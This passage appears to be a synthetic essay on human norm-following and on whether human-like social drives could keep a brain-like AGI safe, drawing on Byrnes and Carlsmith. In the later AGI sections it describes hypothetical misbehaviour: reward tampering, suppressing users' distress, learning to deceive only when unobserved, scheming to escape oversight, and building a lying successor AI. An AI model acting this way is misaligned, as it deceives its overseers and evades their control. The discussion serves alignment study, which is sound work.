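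The psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed in 2013 that punished acts come to feel bad regardless of their results. In his account, the brain can judge an action by predicting its results with a world model, or by using a stored value learned from past rewards and punishments for that action. Suppose a boy likes grabbing his brother's toys, which is worth 2 to him, but his mother always scolds him, which is worth −6, for a total of −4. If the stored value of grabbing starts at 0 and the learning rate is one quarter, it falls to −1 after the first scolding and −1.75 after the second. One day his mother is out. His world model predicts a value of 2 and no scolding, but the stored value is still −1.75, so grabbing feels wrong. Whether he grabs the toys depends on which judgment has more influence.

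The accounts overlap. Kelly leaves open whether the inborn system supplies its own motivation or relies on shame, disgust or the urge to imitate. If it relies on shame, Kelly's account begins to resemble Byrnes's. But the two accounts make some different predictions.

| Account | Source of the motive | What would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited norm psychology | Inborn machinery for rules | Children everywhere treat new rules as binding at about the same age, with little correction from adults |
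| Heyes | General learning and ways of thinking that children get from others | Children whom adults seldom correct or talk to about rules are late to grasp and enforce them |
| Byrnes | Imagined approval from admired people | People lose interest in a rule when they stop admiring those who keep it |
| Cushman | Past punishment of the act | Discomfort follows the physical act, even when it is harmless, and fades after enough unpunished violations |

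Supporters of the first account rely heavily on studies of young children. Heyes describes some of this evidence but disputes what it shows. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet plays a game differently from an adult, saying, for example, "No, it does not go like this!" Six-year-olds give up some of their own rewards to punish a child who divided things unfairly between others. But even a three-year-old has already heard "no" thousands of times. The early appearance of these behaviors would be better evidence if researchers could show that the children had had little chance to learn them.

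Cushman's best evidence comes from an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2012, in which people acted out pretend violence, such as hitting an experimenter's artificial leg with a hammer or banging a toy baby against a table. The participants knew that nobody would get hurt, but their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do the same things or made similar movements with no violent meaning. A dislike of harmful results can't easily explain this, unless the participants couldn't help imagining real harm.

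### Two people who did not learn the rules

If culture supplies the rules, an ordinary upbringing should instill them in anyone whose brain can absorb them. In 1999, Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described two adults in whom it had not, although both had grown up in stable homes with educated parents and their siblings had no such problems. Both had damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. One was a 20-year-old woman who had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months, and the other was a 23-year-old man who had had a brain tumor removed at three months.

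Both patients had normal intelligence, but they stole, lied and attacked people, and they showed little guilt. Punishment didn't change their behavior. When Anderson's team gave them moral dilemmas, they reasoned like children of about ten, mostly about avoiding punishment. People who suffer similar damage as adults often behave badly too, but they can usually still explain the rules. This suggests that the two patients never learned the rules properly, rather than learning them and then losing control.

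The patients also kept choosing the losing decks in a card game where some decks pay well at first but lose money overall. The game involved no social norm, so the damage may have made it hard for them to learn from bad results of any kind. That would fit Cushman's and Heyes's accounts better than damage to a special system for norms would, although the same region could support both general learning and a system for norms.

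These two histories are good evidence that a person can grow up surrounded by norms without internalizing them, but weak evidence about which mechanism was missing. There are only two cases, and patients with similar damage who behave well may never come to researchers' attention. The two patients also weren't ruthless consequentialists, because they planned badly for themselves too and could not hold down jobs.

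### Waiting at a pointless red light

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) recreated the empty road as a simple computer task. Participants, each alone and anonymous, moved a circle to a red traffic light and then across a finishing line. They started with a dollar and lost five cents every second. The instructions said that they would earn the most by finishing as fast as possible, but that the rule was to wait for the green light, which came on after 12 seconds. Waiting cost them about half their money. Participants who went early faced no punishment and harmed nobody.

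About 66 percent of 7,732 people waited. The rate was 70 percent among those who went straight into the task and 58 percent among those who first had to answer questions about how much waiting would cost, so inattention explains some of the waiting but far from all of it. In a version with no traffic light, where the rule was to stay in a gray area until a cross disappeared, 60 percent obeyed.

To find out why, the researchers asked another group whether they would wait or go early if various shares of other people disapproved of breaking the rule. Nineteen percent said they would wait even if hardly anyone disapproved, 29 percent would go early even if nearly everyone did, and 30 percent would wait once enough people disapproved. The rest gave answers with no clear pattern. Across their experiments, Gächter and colleagues estimate that about 23 percent of people followed the rule whatever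 others did or thought.

A further experiment with about 2,000 people added ordinary reasons for obeying, one at a time.

| Result of going early | A ruthless agent would | People who waited |
|---|---|---|
| None | Go early | 55% |
| The Red Cross loses a $1 donation | Go early | 61% |
| The same, plus a 10% chance of losing all earnings | Go early | 62% |
| The same, plus a 90% chance of losing all earnings | Wait | 78% |

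If everyone had been a ruthless consequentialist who cared only about money, nobody would have obeyed in the first three cases and everyone would have obeyed in the fourth. But most people obeyed when they had nothing to gain from it, and about a fifth disobeyed when they would almost certainly lose money by doing so.

Other people's behavior also influenced participants, mainly when others broke the rule. Participants who repeated the task alone waited 77 percent of the time. This fell to 55 percent when they watched six earlier participants all go early, but watching everyone wait made little difference. A single rule-breaker in a group lowered the rate by about eight percentage points. *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) also found that seeing violations led to more of them.

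The participants may not have internalized anything, since they had heard of the rule only a minute earlier, and they may have wanted to please the experimenter. Gächter and colleagues reply that a rule is by nature a demand to behave in a certain way, so they wanted to study how people respond to that demand. This is reasonable, but it means that they measured willingness to obey someone in charge as well as respect for norms. Nearly all the participants were American online workers, and waiting cost them less than a dollar, so the rates may not apply to other people or to larger temptations.

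The gray area is hard to explain on Cushman's account, because nobody has ever punished these people for leaving one too soon. He would have to say that they learned to dislike disobedience in general. The result fits the other accounts more easily. Participants who were more prone to shame were also more likely to wait, which is what Byrnes would expect.

People who are more willing to follow pointless rules also seem to be more honest. *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* describes an experiment in which 65 people placed 30 balls one by one and could choose to follow a rule that cost them money. About a week later, they rolled a die in private and reported the result. Those who had followed the rule more often tended to report lower rolls, with a modest correlation of −0.29.

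### Honesty across countries

If people absorb norms from those around them, people from countries where cheating is common should cheat more, even when everyone faces the same temptation. Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, tested this with 2,568 students in 23 countries. They scored each country on corruption, tax evasion and political fraud, using data from 2003, when most of the students were children. The students then rolled a die in private and reported the result. Each was paid the number of units they reported, except that a six paid nothing, so an honest group would average 2.5 units.

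Students from the countries with less rule-breaking claimed 3.17 units on average, and students from the other countries claimed 3.53. The two groups gained 27 and 41 percent of the most they could have gained by lying. The estimated share of completely honest people ranged from 4 to 87 percent across countries and was lower where rule-breaking was common.

The share of people who lied as much as they could also varied, from under 1 percent to 38 percent, but it was unrelated to how common rule-breaking was in the country. Corrupt surroundings apparently produced more students who bent the truth a little, but not more ruthless ones. The researchers told everyone to roll twice and report only the first roll. Many students seem to have kept feeling honest by reporting the better roll instead. If everyone did this, the average claim would be 3.47, which is very close to the average for students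 from the more corrupt countries.

The students were too young to have caused their countries' corruption. But the countries differ in wealth, history and much else, so comparing 23 of them can't isolate the effect of norms. It would help to observe people from many countries in the same city under the same law.

### Diplomats who could ignore parking tickets

New York provided almost exactly that until 2002. Diplomats at the United Nations had immunity, so the city could ticket their cars but couldn't make them pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million. Most often they had parked in a loading zone, typically in front of someone else's driveway or business. p was high, because the police saw the cars and wrote the tickets, but L was close to zero.

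*Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) compares the unpaid parking tickets of UN diplomats from 149 countries in New York, where diplomatic immunity protected them from fines. Diplomats from the Scandinavian countries, Canada and Japan had no unpaid tickets, while Egyptian diplomats averaged 141 each per year. If only punishment restrained people, nearly all of the diplomats would have parked wherever they liked. In late 2002 the city began taking away the diplomatic license plates of cars with several unpaid tickets, and violations fell by about 98 percent.

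| Country | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Brazil | 30.3 | 0.23 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |

Fisman and Miguel found that diplomats from more corrupt countries had more unpaid tickets, even after adjusting for region, national income and other factors. The unadjusted correlation was weak, however, at about 0.18. Kuwait had the worst record despite a fairly low level of corruption. Some very small missions had no violations, perhaps because the two legal parking spaces each mission had were enough for them. *Narrow Replication of Fisman and Miguel's (2007a) ‘Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement’* (Albergaria and Fávero, 2017) confirmed the main findings with a method designed for data containing many zeros.

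The Norwegians' good behavior is hard to explain without norms, but internalized norms need not explain all of it. Immunity protected diplomats from penalties in New York, but not from their own foreign ministries. A Norwegian with 200 unpaid tickets might have embarrassed his government and damaged his career, while an official from a country where such behavior was normal had less to fear at home. Attitudes toward the United States also mattered. In *Cultures of Corruption*, an earlier version of the study, Fisman and Miguel report significantly more violations among diplomats from countries where the public viewed the United States less favorably.

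Diplomats also got more tickets the longer they stayed, and the increase was especially large among those from countries with little corruption. They may just have learned how safe it was to park illegally, but Cushman's account also predicts this pattern. If the boy grabs the toy while his mother is out, the stored value rises from −1.75 to −0.81, and after three such grabs it is above zero. A norm that nobody enforces may therefore weaken even in people who brought it from home.

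Fisman and Miguel conclude that enforcement had a larger effect here than the differences in norms between countries. That is true of total violations, but diplomats with no tickets had nothing to reduce, so the 98 percent drop mostly reflects the worst offenders. Norms restrained some diplomats without any help from the city, and enforcement stopped nearly all the rest, probably without changing how they felt about the parking rules.

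### Norms that command cruelty

If people adopt whatever rules those around them respect, they can adopt terrible ones. Heyes notes that nearly all societies forbid killing and assault but vary widely in how much harm to women and outsiders they tolerate. Gächter and colleagues also point out that rule-following can serve atrocities.

The historian Christopher Browning described such a case in *Ordinary Men* (1992). In July 1942, a German police battalion of about 500 men, most of them middle-aged and from Hamburg, received orders to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów in Poland. Their visibly upset commander offered to excuse any older men who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen stepped forward. Browning estimates that between 10 and 20 percent of the men assigned to shoot eventually got out of it, and those who did suffered no serious punishment.

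Fear can't explain why the rest went on, and they gained nothing by it. Browning emphasizes conformity. Refusing meant leaving the killing to their comrades, and many men didn't want to look weak in front of them. Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion, argued that the men killed because they hated Jews and thought the killing was right. On either reading, they were not acting as ruthless consequentialists. The killing made many of them physically sick, and a man who cared only about his own interests would have accepted the commander's offer not to take part.

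Internalized norms therefore make people predictable to others who share them, but the norms protect only the people they cover. They can also override sympathy, the drive that might otherwise have saved the victims.

### Why people punish rule-breakers

Norms would not last long if people only followed them and never enforced them. Enforcing a norm takes time and makes enemies, so people need a motive to do that as well as a motive to comply. Sripada and Stich posit an inborn motive to enforce norms. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward can supply the motive. If a young soldier admires a captain who hates lateness, he can impress the captain by being punctual, and also by snapping at a comrade who isn't.

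One of Byrnes's readers found a gap in this explanation. Snapping at the latecomer impresses the captain only if the captain already knows that people get angry about things they disapprove of. If nobody had ever punished anyone for breaking a norm, the captain couldn't infer from the soldier's anger that he loves punctuality, and the soldier would have no reason to expect approval for snapping. Approval could keep punishment going once it existed, but something else must have started it. Sympathy for victims might explain why people punish harmful acts, but they also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

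Byrnes accepted the point and suggested two steps. At first, people get angry for reasons that have nothing to do with norms. If one sister wants pizza for dinner and the other keeps arguing for sushi, the first starts to treat the second as an enemy for making the evening worse. Everyone sees many such quarrels and learns that people who are angry with someone usually dislike what that person is doing. Anger can then work as a signal. The soldier knows that the captain will take his outburst as proof that he cares about punctuality, so the outburst feels good to him.

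The reader found this plausible, provided that Byrnes could explain what turns someone from a friend into an enemy, which he says he hasn't worked out in detail. One advantage of the proposal is that it needs no special instinct for punishment. It has more trouble explaining laboratory games in which anonymous players pay to punish someone who cheated a third person. These players have nobody to impress, so Byrnes would have to appeal to imagined onlookers again.

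Once punishment exists, it might shape feelings over many generations. Anagnou and colleagues simulated 100 agents that ate from a shared food supply and could evolve different responses to their moods. When the agents only competed, they evolved to eat more when in a bad mood, and they used up the food until the population collapsed. When agents could also punish those who took too much, they evolved to eat less when in a bad mood, as if feeling bad were a sign that others disapproved. The researchers suggest that bad moods could then restrain greed without anyone having to make sacrifices to punish others. But they built the ability to punish into every agent, so the simulation can't show how punishment began.

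Enforcement also affects the form norms take. Someone who misses a day of communal work may be lazy or may have a sick child, and his neighbors often can't tell which. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) propose that societies deal with this ambiguity by adopting rules without exceptions, even though judging each case separately would sometimes give better results.

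### Whether institutions depend on people who want to follow rules

Byrnes replies to Barnett that about 99 percent of people want to uphold norms, and he uses the same claim to explain why institutions work. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he argues that such a large majority of honest officials can find and remove the few who are dishonest. The 99 percent figure is his own estimate, and he cites no survey for it there.

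He gives two reasons for doubting that clever design could replace internalized norms. First, foreign powers have often given corrupt countries good constitutions, but the countries did not become like Switzerland. Second, some organizations run on cryptocurrency software so that their members needn't trust each other. He says that in about ten years these organizations have done little of note outside their own networks and have occasionally lost their money to hackers.

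The opposing view is that checks and incentives are the main reason people behave well. James Madison defended it in a 1788 *Federalist* essay, writing that government would be unnecessary "if men were angels". He wanted to divide power among officials whose ambitions would lead them to block each other, so that the system would not depend on their virtue. The diplomats' behavior supports his view. They included people from some of the best-governed countries in the world, but only the threat of losing their license plates cleared the loading zones.

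The red-light experiments don't support a figure as high as 99 percent either, since 29 percent of one group would have broken the rule whatever others thought. But that rule was pointless, and someone who ignores it might still refuse a bribe. A more serious problem is that wanting to follow norms doesn't make people honest if the local norm is to share the bribes. Byrnes recognizes this when he says a society must also go through a long and difficult process to acquire the right norms.

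A simple calculation suggests that each side is partly right. Suppose a payment from a city's funds needs three signatures, and any honest signer will stop a theft. The table shows how many attempted thefts would succeed.

| Share of officials who are corrupt | One signature | Three signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 8 |
| 100% | All | All |

The extra signatures make theft extremely rare if almost everyone is honest, so Madison is right that design matters. But if everyone is corrupt, the signatures achieve nothing unless the signers have a selfish reason to stop each other. Madison hoped ambition would provide that reason, but three corrupt signers can usually gain more by splitting the money.

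The calculation also assumes that the signers are chosen at random. A corrupt treasurer would try to choose the other two himself, and if he succeeded, even the city with 1 percent corruption could lose its money. Someone has to notice what he is doing and be willing to challenge him, even though this often hurts her own career. Incentives such as rewards for reporting fraud can help, but the city also needs officials who will pay the rewards and not warn the treasurer.

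## Whether social drives and norms would restrain a brain-like AGI

A baby inherits a reward function that her parents don't choose, and it responds to faces, voices and, if Byrnes is right, what other people feel. A brain-like AGI would have whatever reward function its developers gave it, and its ability to learn and plan would not supply anything they left out. Even if social drives and norms explain all of human restraint, they may do nothing to restrain an AGI unless someone builds in the drives.

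David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, argued in the 2025 book chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that future agents could learn from measurable signals such as profits, exam results and health data. If a user asked to get fitter, the agent might be rewarded for a combination of his heart rate, sleep and daily steps, which would be adjusted according to his satisfaction. Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that such an agent could earn more reward by strapping the step counter to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise and preventing him from switching it off. Silver hopes that the agent would notice people's distress and change course. But if distress is only another measurement in the reward, the agent gains as much by suppressing the signs of distress as by relieving it.

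### Raising an AGI among people

Newcomers to AI safety often suggest raising an AGI in a loving family so that it picks up the family's values as a child would. In *Two paths forward*, the twelfth post of his introductory series, Byrnes compares this to raising a wolf or a chimpanzee at home, where the animal sometimes mauls someone. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI risk, who pointed out that growing up kind in response to kind parents is itself an inherited trait. An AI that wanted only paperclips would lack this trait, so a loving upbringing would not change its goal.

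But the family would teach it which remarks hurt, which promises people remember, and when they check. Byrnes says that psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others ended up making them better at faking it.

Parents can also punish lying, and on Cushman's account of norms, the punishment could make lying feel bad in itself. But the AGI would keep learning after it left home, and every useful lie that went unnoticed would weaken its aversion to lying, just as grabbing toys without being punished weakened the boy's aversion to grabbing.

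As a starting point, Byrnes therefore suggests mostly ignoring the childhood environment. But he notes that people from very different cultures do end up with different ideas of a good life. An AGI's early experience would also matter more if the AGI took irreversible steps soon after leaving that environment, or edited its own code to preserve its values at the time.

Byrnes thinks that raising an AGI in a loving family would probably work if it had suitable social drives, but developers might not have the patience. Computer chips switch about 10 million times faster than neurons. Even if developers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running operations in parallel, the AGI would still think 1,000 times faster than a person and live through about 20 years in a week. If it also needed, say, 5,000 hours of conversation with people, those would take 30 weeks, unless many copies talked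 to different people and pooled what they learned. A rival company could skip the conversations. Byrnes suggests that the AGI might learn mostly from videos, which can run at any speed.

### Rewarding good conduct that people can see

The AGI that learned to lie about travel schedules showed how a penalty for lying can become a penalty for getting caught. An obvious remedy is for developers to set traps. They could make a door look unguarded, punish the AGI whenever it tries to get out, and hope that it comes to dislike the idea of escaping.

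In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes compares such an AGI to a prisoner who has been caught trying to escape and punished several times. One day a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus outside is about to take the inmates to a country that won't send them back. Nobody would expect him to wait in his cell for the police. His punishments taught him that those particular attempts were mistakes, but he still wants to be free. Being caught in traps would likewise make the AGI better at telling real opportunities from fake ones.

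The comparison assumes that the AGI wants to get out, as the prisoner did. Byrnes thinks it would, since a free copy of itself with money and computers would be useful for almost any goal. Supervisors also miss some violations, so training rewards some sneaky acts. He grants that good AI assistants might catch enough small faults, such as flattery, to keep them from growing into serious deception, but he doesn't accept that they would catch everything.

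Byrnes argues that learning programs already handle rules with exceptions, so an AGI might not settle on "never lie" just because it is simpler than "never lie when someone might check". Such programs can learn, for example, that Pac-Man should avoid the ghosts except when the ghosts turn blue.

Human social drives avoid these difficulties, if Byrnes is right, because they respond to thoughts as well as to outward conduct.

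### What copying human drives would take

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines a team that has built a brain-like AGI, found it ruthless, and asked him what code to write. He would start from Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and he lists three ingredients.

The reward function would need access to the AGI's concepts of human feelings, but the AGI's world model would consist of unlabeled patterns, one of which might stand for disappointment. Developers could give the AGI humanlike emotions of its own, so that whatever recognized its own disappointment could also recognize other people's, as in the circuit Byrnes proposes for the brain. Or they could let it watch people, then search its network for the patterns that stand for emotions and label them. Byrnes leans toward labeling. He doubts that writing the concepts by hand makes sense, because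 most of the work is connecting each emotion to the sights, sounds and situations that go with it, and the AGI has to learn those connections.

The AGI would then have to apply the concepts to real people. To help it do this, Byrnes would use ordinary machine-learning detectors for faces and speech and make paying attention to people somewhat rewarding.

Lastly, the reward would have to depend on what the AGI thought those people felt. Watching videos could produce Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because nobody in a video is thinking about the viewer. To want approval, the AGI would have to talk with people who could be pleased or annoyed with it. Unlike the parents of teenagers, developers could choose whom the AGI admired.

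Detecting faces and speech is easier than modeling human emotions and moods. Nobody has a complete working model of those, and Byrnes doesn't know how to get one soon or whether the existing fragments would be enough. The brain circuit he wants to copy is also still a hypothesis. In *Two paths forward*, he suggests that researchers might realistically hope to understand the 20 percent of the circuitry that produces 80 percent of human social behavior.

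Developers could leave out the nasty drives by fixing the friend–enemy setting so that it was always positive. The AGI would then never enjoy anyone's suffering. But an AGI that recognized feelings in others by having them itself might not recognize spite in people if it had never felt spite. Byrnes thinks it might need a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training.

Labels can also go wrong over time, a problem Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose developers have labeled the pattern for "this person is pleased with me". If the reward function keeps learning from new examples, the AGI will eventually reach situations where the examples are misleading, perhaps because it has invented a drug that makes people look pleased. If the reward function stops learning, the AGI's ideas will keep changing until the old label means something else. Byrnes finds both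 outcomes intuitively unacceptable but mostly favors continued learning, because that is how human values already work.

A small experiment supports the claim that the reward has to depend on others' feelings. In 2025 Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man reported on simulated agents that learned by reinforcement to keep their own bodies healthy. Some agents could observe how their partner was doing. For others, the researchers coupled the two agents' internal states, so that one agent's distress reduced the other's well-being. Agents learned to help only when their states were coupled.

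Byrnes would have predicted this result. But the researchers could link the agents directly, which avoids the hardest step. An AGI has no such link to anyone's feelings and must infer them from evidence that it could misread or learn to manipulate.

### Caring about the wrong beings

An AGI with social drives might be as indifferent to some people as most of us are to bacteria. It might also care so much about teddy bears that it gave them resources that people needed.

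Human sympathy has no fixed boundary that could be copied into a brain-like AGI. Almost everyone cares about family and almost nobody cares about bacteria, but people disagree about flies, and someone who thinks of bees as little machines may change their mind after reading a blog post. Byrnes speculates that adults in ancient Mesopotamia responded to realistic statues as if they were alive, which would help explain why they fed and dressed their idols and took them to visit other idols.

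He would address this by tuning the detectors to people and not to animals, expecting the AGI to treat animals well insofar as people wanted it to. He thinks people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice, but that would offer little protection to farm animals.

Even with good detectors, an AGI could reason its way out of sympathy. People who find someone's suffering unpleasant often decide that the sufferer doesn't count, and an AGI with the same drive would have the same motive to do so. A commenter on Byrnes's post worries about concern that fades with distance, as it might in an AGI devoted to national security. Someone ten times as far away would count for a hundredth as much if concern fell with the square of the distance, and for a ten-thousandth as much if it fell with the fourth power, which would hardly affect any decision.

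The AGI might also come to value the approval of a group of its own copies instead of humanity's, a possibility raised by a commenter on another of Byrnes's posts. This seems a serious danger, since the copies would probably work together much of the time and might find one another easier to please than people.

### Good conduct with no chance of getting caught

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether approval could restrain an agent that had nothing to fear from people. He presents the question as an imagined argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

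The pessimist says that an AGI that wanted admiration could get more of it by brainwashing people than by deserving it. Ordinary honesty may also depend on some risk of getting caught. Byrnes considers himself more scrupulous than most people, and when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. He imagines this because it could happen. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody could conceivably uncover, so the thought of getting caught would no longer deter it.

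The optimist looks more closely at the same example. Byrnes worries about getting caught even in lies that the other person wouldn't much mind. But he will happily disagree with someone in public, knowing that it will annoy them and lower their opinion of him, if he is confident that he is right. He concludes that he is mainly protecting his idea of himself as honest and correct. Getting caught makes it more painful to fall short of that idea, but he would have fallen short even if nobody found out. The table compares this motive with fear of exposure alone.

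| Situation | An agent that only fears exposure | An agent that takes pride in honesty |
|---|---|---|
| A useful lie that the listener wouldn't mind | Tells it | Avoids it |
| A truth that will annoy people | Keeps quiet if their opinion matters | Says it |
| A useful lie that nobody could discover | Tells it | Avoids it |

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) explains how pride could work when nobody is watching. In its example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise, and he sees a way to trick Hugh into thinking him honest. The plan would look excellent if Alex judged it by how Hugh would feel afterward. But he judges it by how Hugh would react to it now, and he imagines Hugh being appalled. If the later praise is worth 10 to Alex and the imagined reaction is worth −15, he drops the plan, however sure he is that it would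 work. Hugh doesn't have to exist for this to work. People also try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, and they have no reason to manipulate what a cartoon character thinks.

Byrnes connects this with an older idea about AI. An agent that wants its utility function to give the highest possible output will rewrite the function, but an agent that judges the rewrite by its present function will usually refuse, because doing so does nothing for what it values now. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano hoped to build agents that similarly judged plans by a supervisor's approval. Byrnes doubts that Christiano's methods would work for very powerful AI, but he takes human pride as evidence that such a mind is possible.

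Alex may still give in, since praise worth 20 would outweigh the imagined reaction. One commenter suspects that his scruple really comes from wanting to keep Hugh as an ally, because Hugh would turn against him if the truth came out. That explanation doesn't fit a case where Alex is extremely confident that it won't.

Another commenter raises an objection that is harder to answer, asking what would correct an imagined onlooker who began approving of the wrong things. The pessimist similarly says that people go wrong both in isolation and when they have unchecked power, so pride may restrain people only if they have occasional contact with others who can object. An AGI that thought 1,000 times faster than a person and met its developers once a week would experience about 20 years between meetings.

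The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as an example, since he held great power in Singapore for 30 years and in Byrnes's view "stayed pretty sane and humble". Lee's government also detained opponents without trial, so the example is debatable. The optimist adds that if people do need occasional correction, researchers might find the responsible mechanism and adjust it in an AGI. The pessimist doubts this, because the need may come from the updating dilemma.

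Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind would survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the agent's pride were set up the right way. His main evidence is an honest man's account of his own mind, but that man has never had much power over others. Leopold's career and the Swiss leadership experiments are better evidence about power, and on the whole they support a more pessimistic view.

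### Goals that crowd out pride

Sympathy Reward makes an agent want a result, namely that people feel good. Byrnes thinks that by itself it would produce an odd kind of ruthless superintelligence that might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. He relies on pride to prevent this, because an agent can be proud of what it is doing regardless of the result. An agent can hold both motives by adding up their values for each plan it considers.

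Suppose an AGI wants regulators to approve a new vaccine quickly, but the trial has shown an awkward side effect. The AGI takes pride in honesty, and any plan that offends that pride loses 30 points. The table compares an AGI that objects only to telling lies itself with one that objects to any deception it causes.

| Plan | Value for the goal | Total if it minds only its own lies | Total if it minds any deception it causes |
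|---|---|---|---|
| Report the side effect | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Falsify the report | 65 | 35 | 35 |
| Mislead the regulators with true statements | 62 | 62 | 32 |
| Build a second AI that will falsify the report | 64 | 64 | 34 |

The AGI will build the second AI if it objects only to telling lies itself, but it will report the side effect if it objects to any deception it causes.

Misleading the regulators with true statements is an example of what AI safety researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. Forbidding one bad plan leads the agent to the next most useful plan, which may be nearly as bad. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this one of the two biggest problems for building AIs that accept correction, in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*

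The second AI shows why an honest agent might not build honest successors. Carlsmith points out that an agent with a rule against lying would refuse to lie now even if refusing led it to tell five lies later, because it is not trying to minimize the number of lies in the world. For the same reason, it might not object to building a successor that lies, if it could do so without lying itself. A successor without scruples would also serve its goal better.

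Byrnes thinks the motives he proposes, if they worked at all, would still hold when an AGI built successors, but he admits he hasn't thought about this very carefully. The story of Alex suggests a reason to agree with him, since Hugh would presumably be as disgusted by a plan to build a liar as by a plan to lie. Pride in being an honest agent therefore covers more than a rule against false statements does. Whether an AGI's pride extended to its successors would depend on what it had learned to imagine. Honest people sometimes hire ruthless lawyers, so their pride in honesty doesn't always extend to those who act for them.

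The pessimist also fears that an AGI that wanted people to be happy and respected social norms might, without ever breaking a norm, gradually shift the norms toward accepting the heroin drips. The optimist replies that an AGI's pride in respecting people could extend to the long-term effects of its actions. On this view, human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, but a superintelligence would notice that it was changing a culture and, if it took such pride, would object to its own plan.

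The pessimist objects that the optimist is being inconsistent by assuming that pride depends on results when caring about them helps, but not when caring about them is dangerous. The optimist answers that people can take pride in the whole story of their lives, including the kind of future they help bring about. This is true of some people, but we still don't know whether acting well now or bringing about a better future would matter more when the two conflicted.

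Byrnes once presented this problem as impossible to solve even in principle, but he now thinks that was wrong. An extremely strong Sympathy Reward would override everything else and an extremely weak one would have no effect, so at some strength in between, sympathy and the AGI's other motives should both matter. He doesn't know what that strength is. In the vaccine example, an AGI that minds any deception scores reporting the side effect at 50 and falsifying the report at 35. If developers doubled the weight on the goal, both plans would score 100, and with any more weight the AGI would falsify the report.

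A safe balance might also not last as an AGI became more powerful. If it could gain 1,000 points from a lie, a penalty of 30 would hardly matter, so its pride would have to grow with the stakes, as people's reluctance to keep a stranger's wallet seemed to do. Carlsmith doubts that an absolute prohibition would be a good alternative, because an AI that could not tolerate any risk of dishonesty might be too cautious to be useful.

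Carlsmith is less worried by the theoretical argument that capable agents will abandon their scruples because an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves it where it started, only poorer. He replies that an agent can refuse to lie and still have consistent preferences at any given moment. Its preferences may shift from one moment to the next, but this could matter much less to its success than other factors do. In the same way, he says, people who want to get ahead in life would usually do better to take a class in public speaking than to make their preferences perfectly consistent.

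### Two routes to pride in honesty

Byrnes wants honesty in particular because his AGI's job would be to work out how the world could defend itself against a ruthless superintelligence and explain the options to people. If it mainly wanted them to like its answer, it would have a reason to reassure them. He calls this his favorite plan, though he also says he hates it and expects it to fail.

Byrnes uses the example of Bob, who becomes a wine connoisseur, to explain how people come to take pride in a trait. On what Byrnes calls the person-first route, Bob admires friends who love wine, and he enjoys imagining their approval as he learns about it. On the desire-first route, Bob starts out loving the taste. This makes people who know about wine exciting to him, so he comes to admire them and then to enjoy imagining what they would think of his expertise.

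If developers used admiration to teach honesty, they could choose whom the AGI admired but not what it learned from that person. Suppose they chose Hugh. The AGI would see Hugh approve of some honest reports, some flattery and some work whose mistakes it had hidden well. It would probably learn to make a good impression on him, because those occasions would have little in common except his approval, and because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest.

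Byrnes therefore prefers to build on something the AGI already enjoys. Developers would make confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful. Any capable agent will want to understand things as a means to its goals, but this one would enjoy understanding for its own sake, so it would admire people who think clearly and say what they have found, and take pride in doing the same. Byrnes explains his own honesty this way, and concedes that he may like the idea partly because it is familiar.

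But loving clarity doesn't always make people truthful. The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel invented data for dozens of papers before younger colleagues exposed him in 2011. He later blamed his love of elegance and order, and his frustration with experiments that gave messy results. An AGI that hated confusion might likewise prefer a neat falsehood to a messy truth, especially when explaining things to people who couldn't check.

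Byrnes's scheme would still include some reward for real people's approval, because the AGI has to want to share its findings with them. He accepts that this reward would also encourage flattery.

He used to think the desire-first route relied partly on a mistaken belief that other people share one's enthusiasms. A very intelligent AGI would soon correct such a mistake, and its pride might then disappear. He now suspects that thoughts about one's own enjoyment and thoughts about other people's reactions activate each other without any false belief. This mechanism would be more durable, but he hasn't settled the details.

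He has also given up the assumption that freezing an AGI's learned reactions, so that later rewards can't change them, would help make it less ruthless. He now thinks that freezing by itself produces things like phobias and caution, while kindness requires a reward that depends on the right thing, such as the belief that someone else is happy. Freezing might preserve honesty that an AGI already had, but it would not create any.

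Byrnes finds the scheme convoluted, and says he would never have thought of it without the human example. It may be too fragile to survive new technologies and an AGI's changes to itself. But he takes it as a sign that there may be simpler solutions nobody has noticed, perhaps including one in which programmers find the relevant concepts inside the AGI and intervene directly.

### Restraint acquired by imitation

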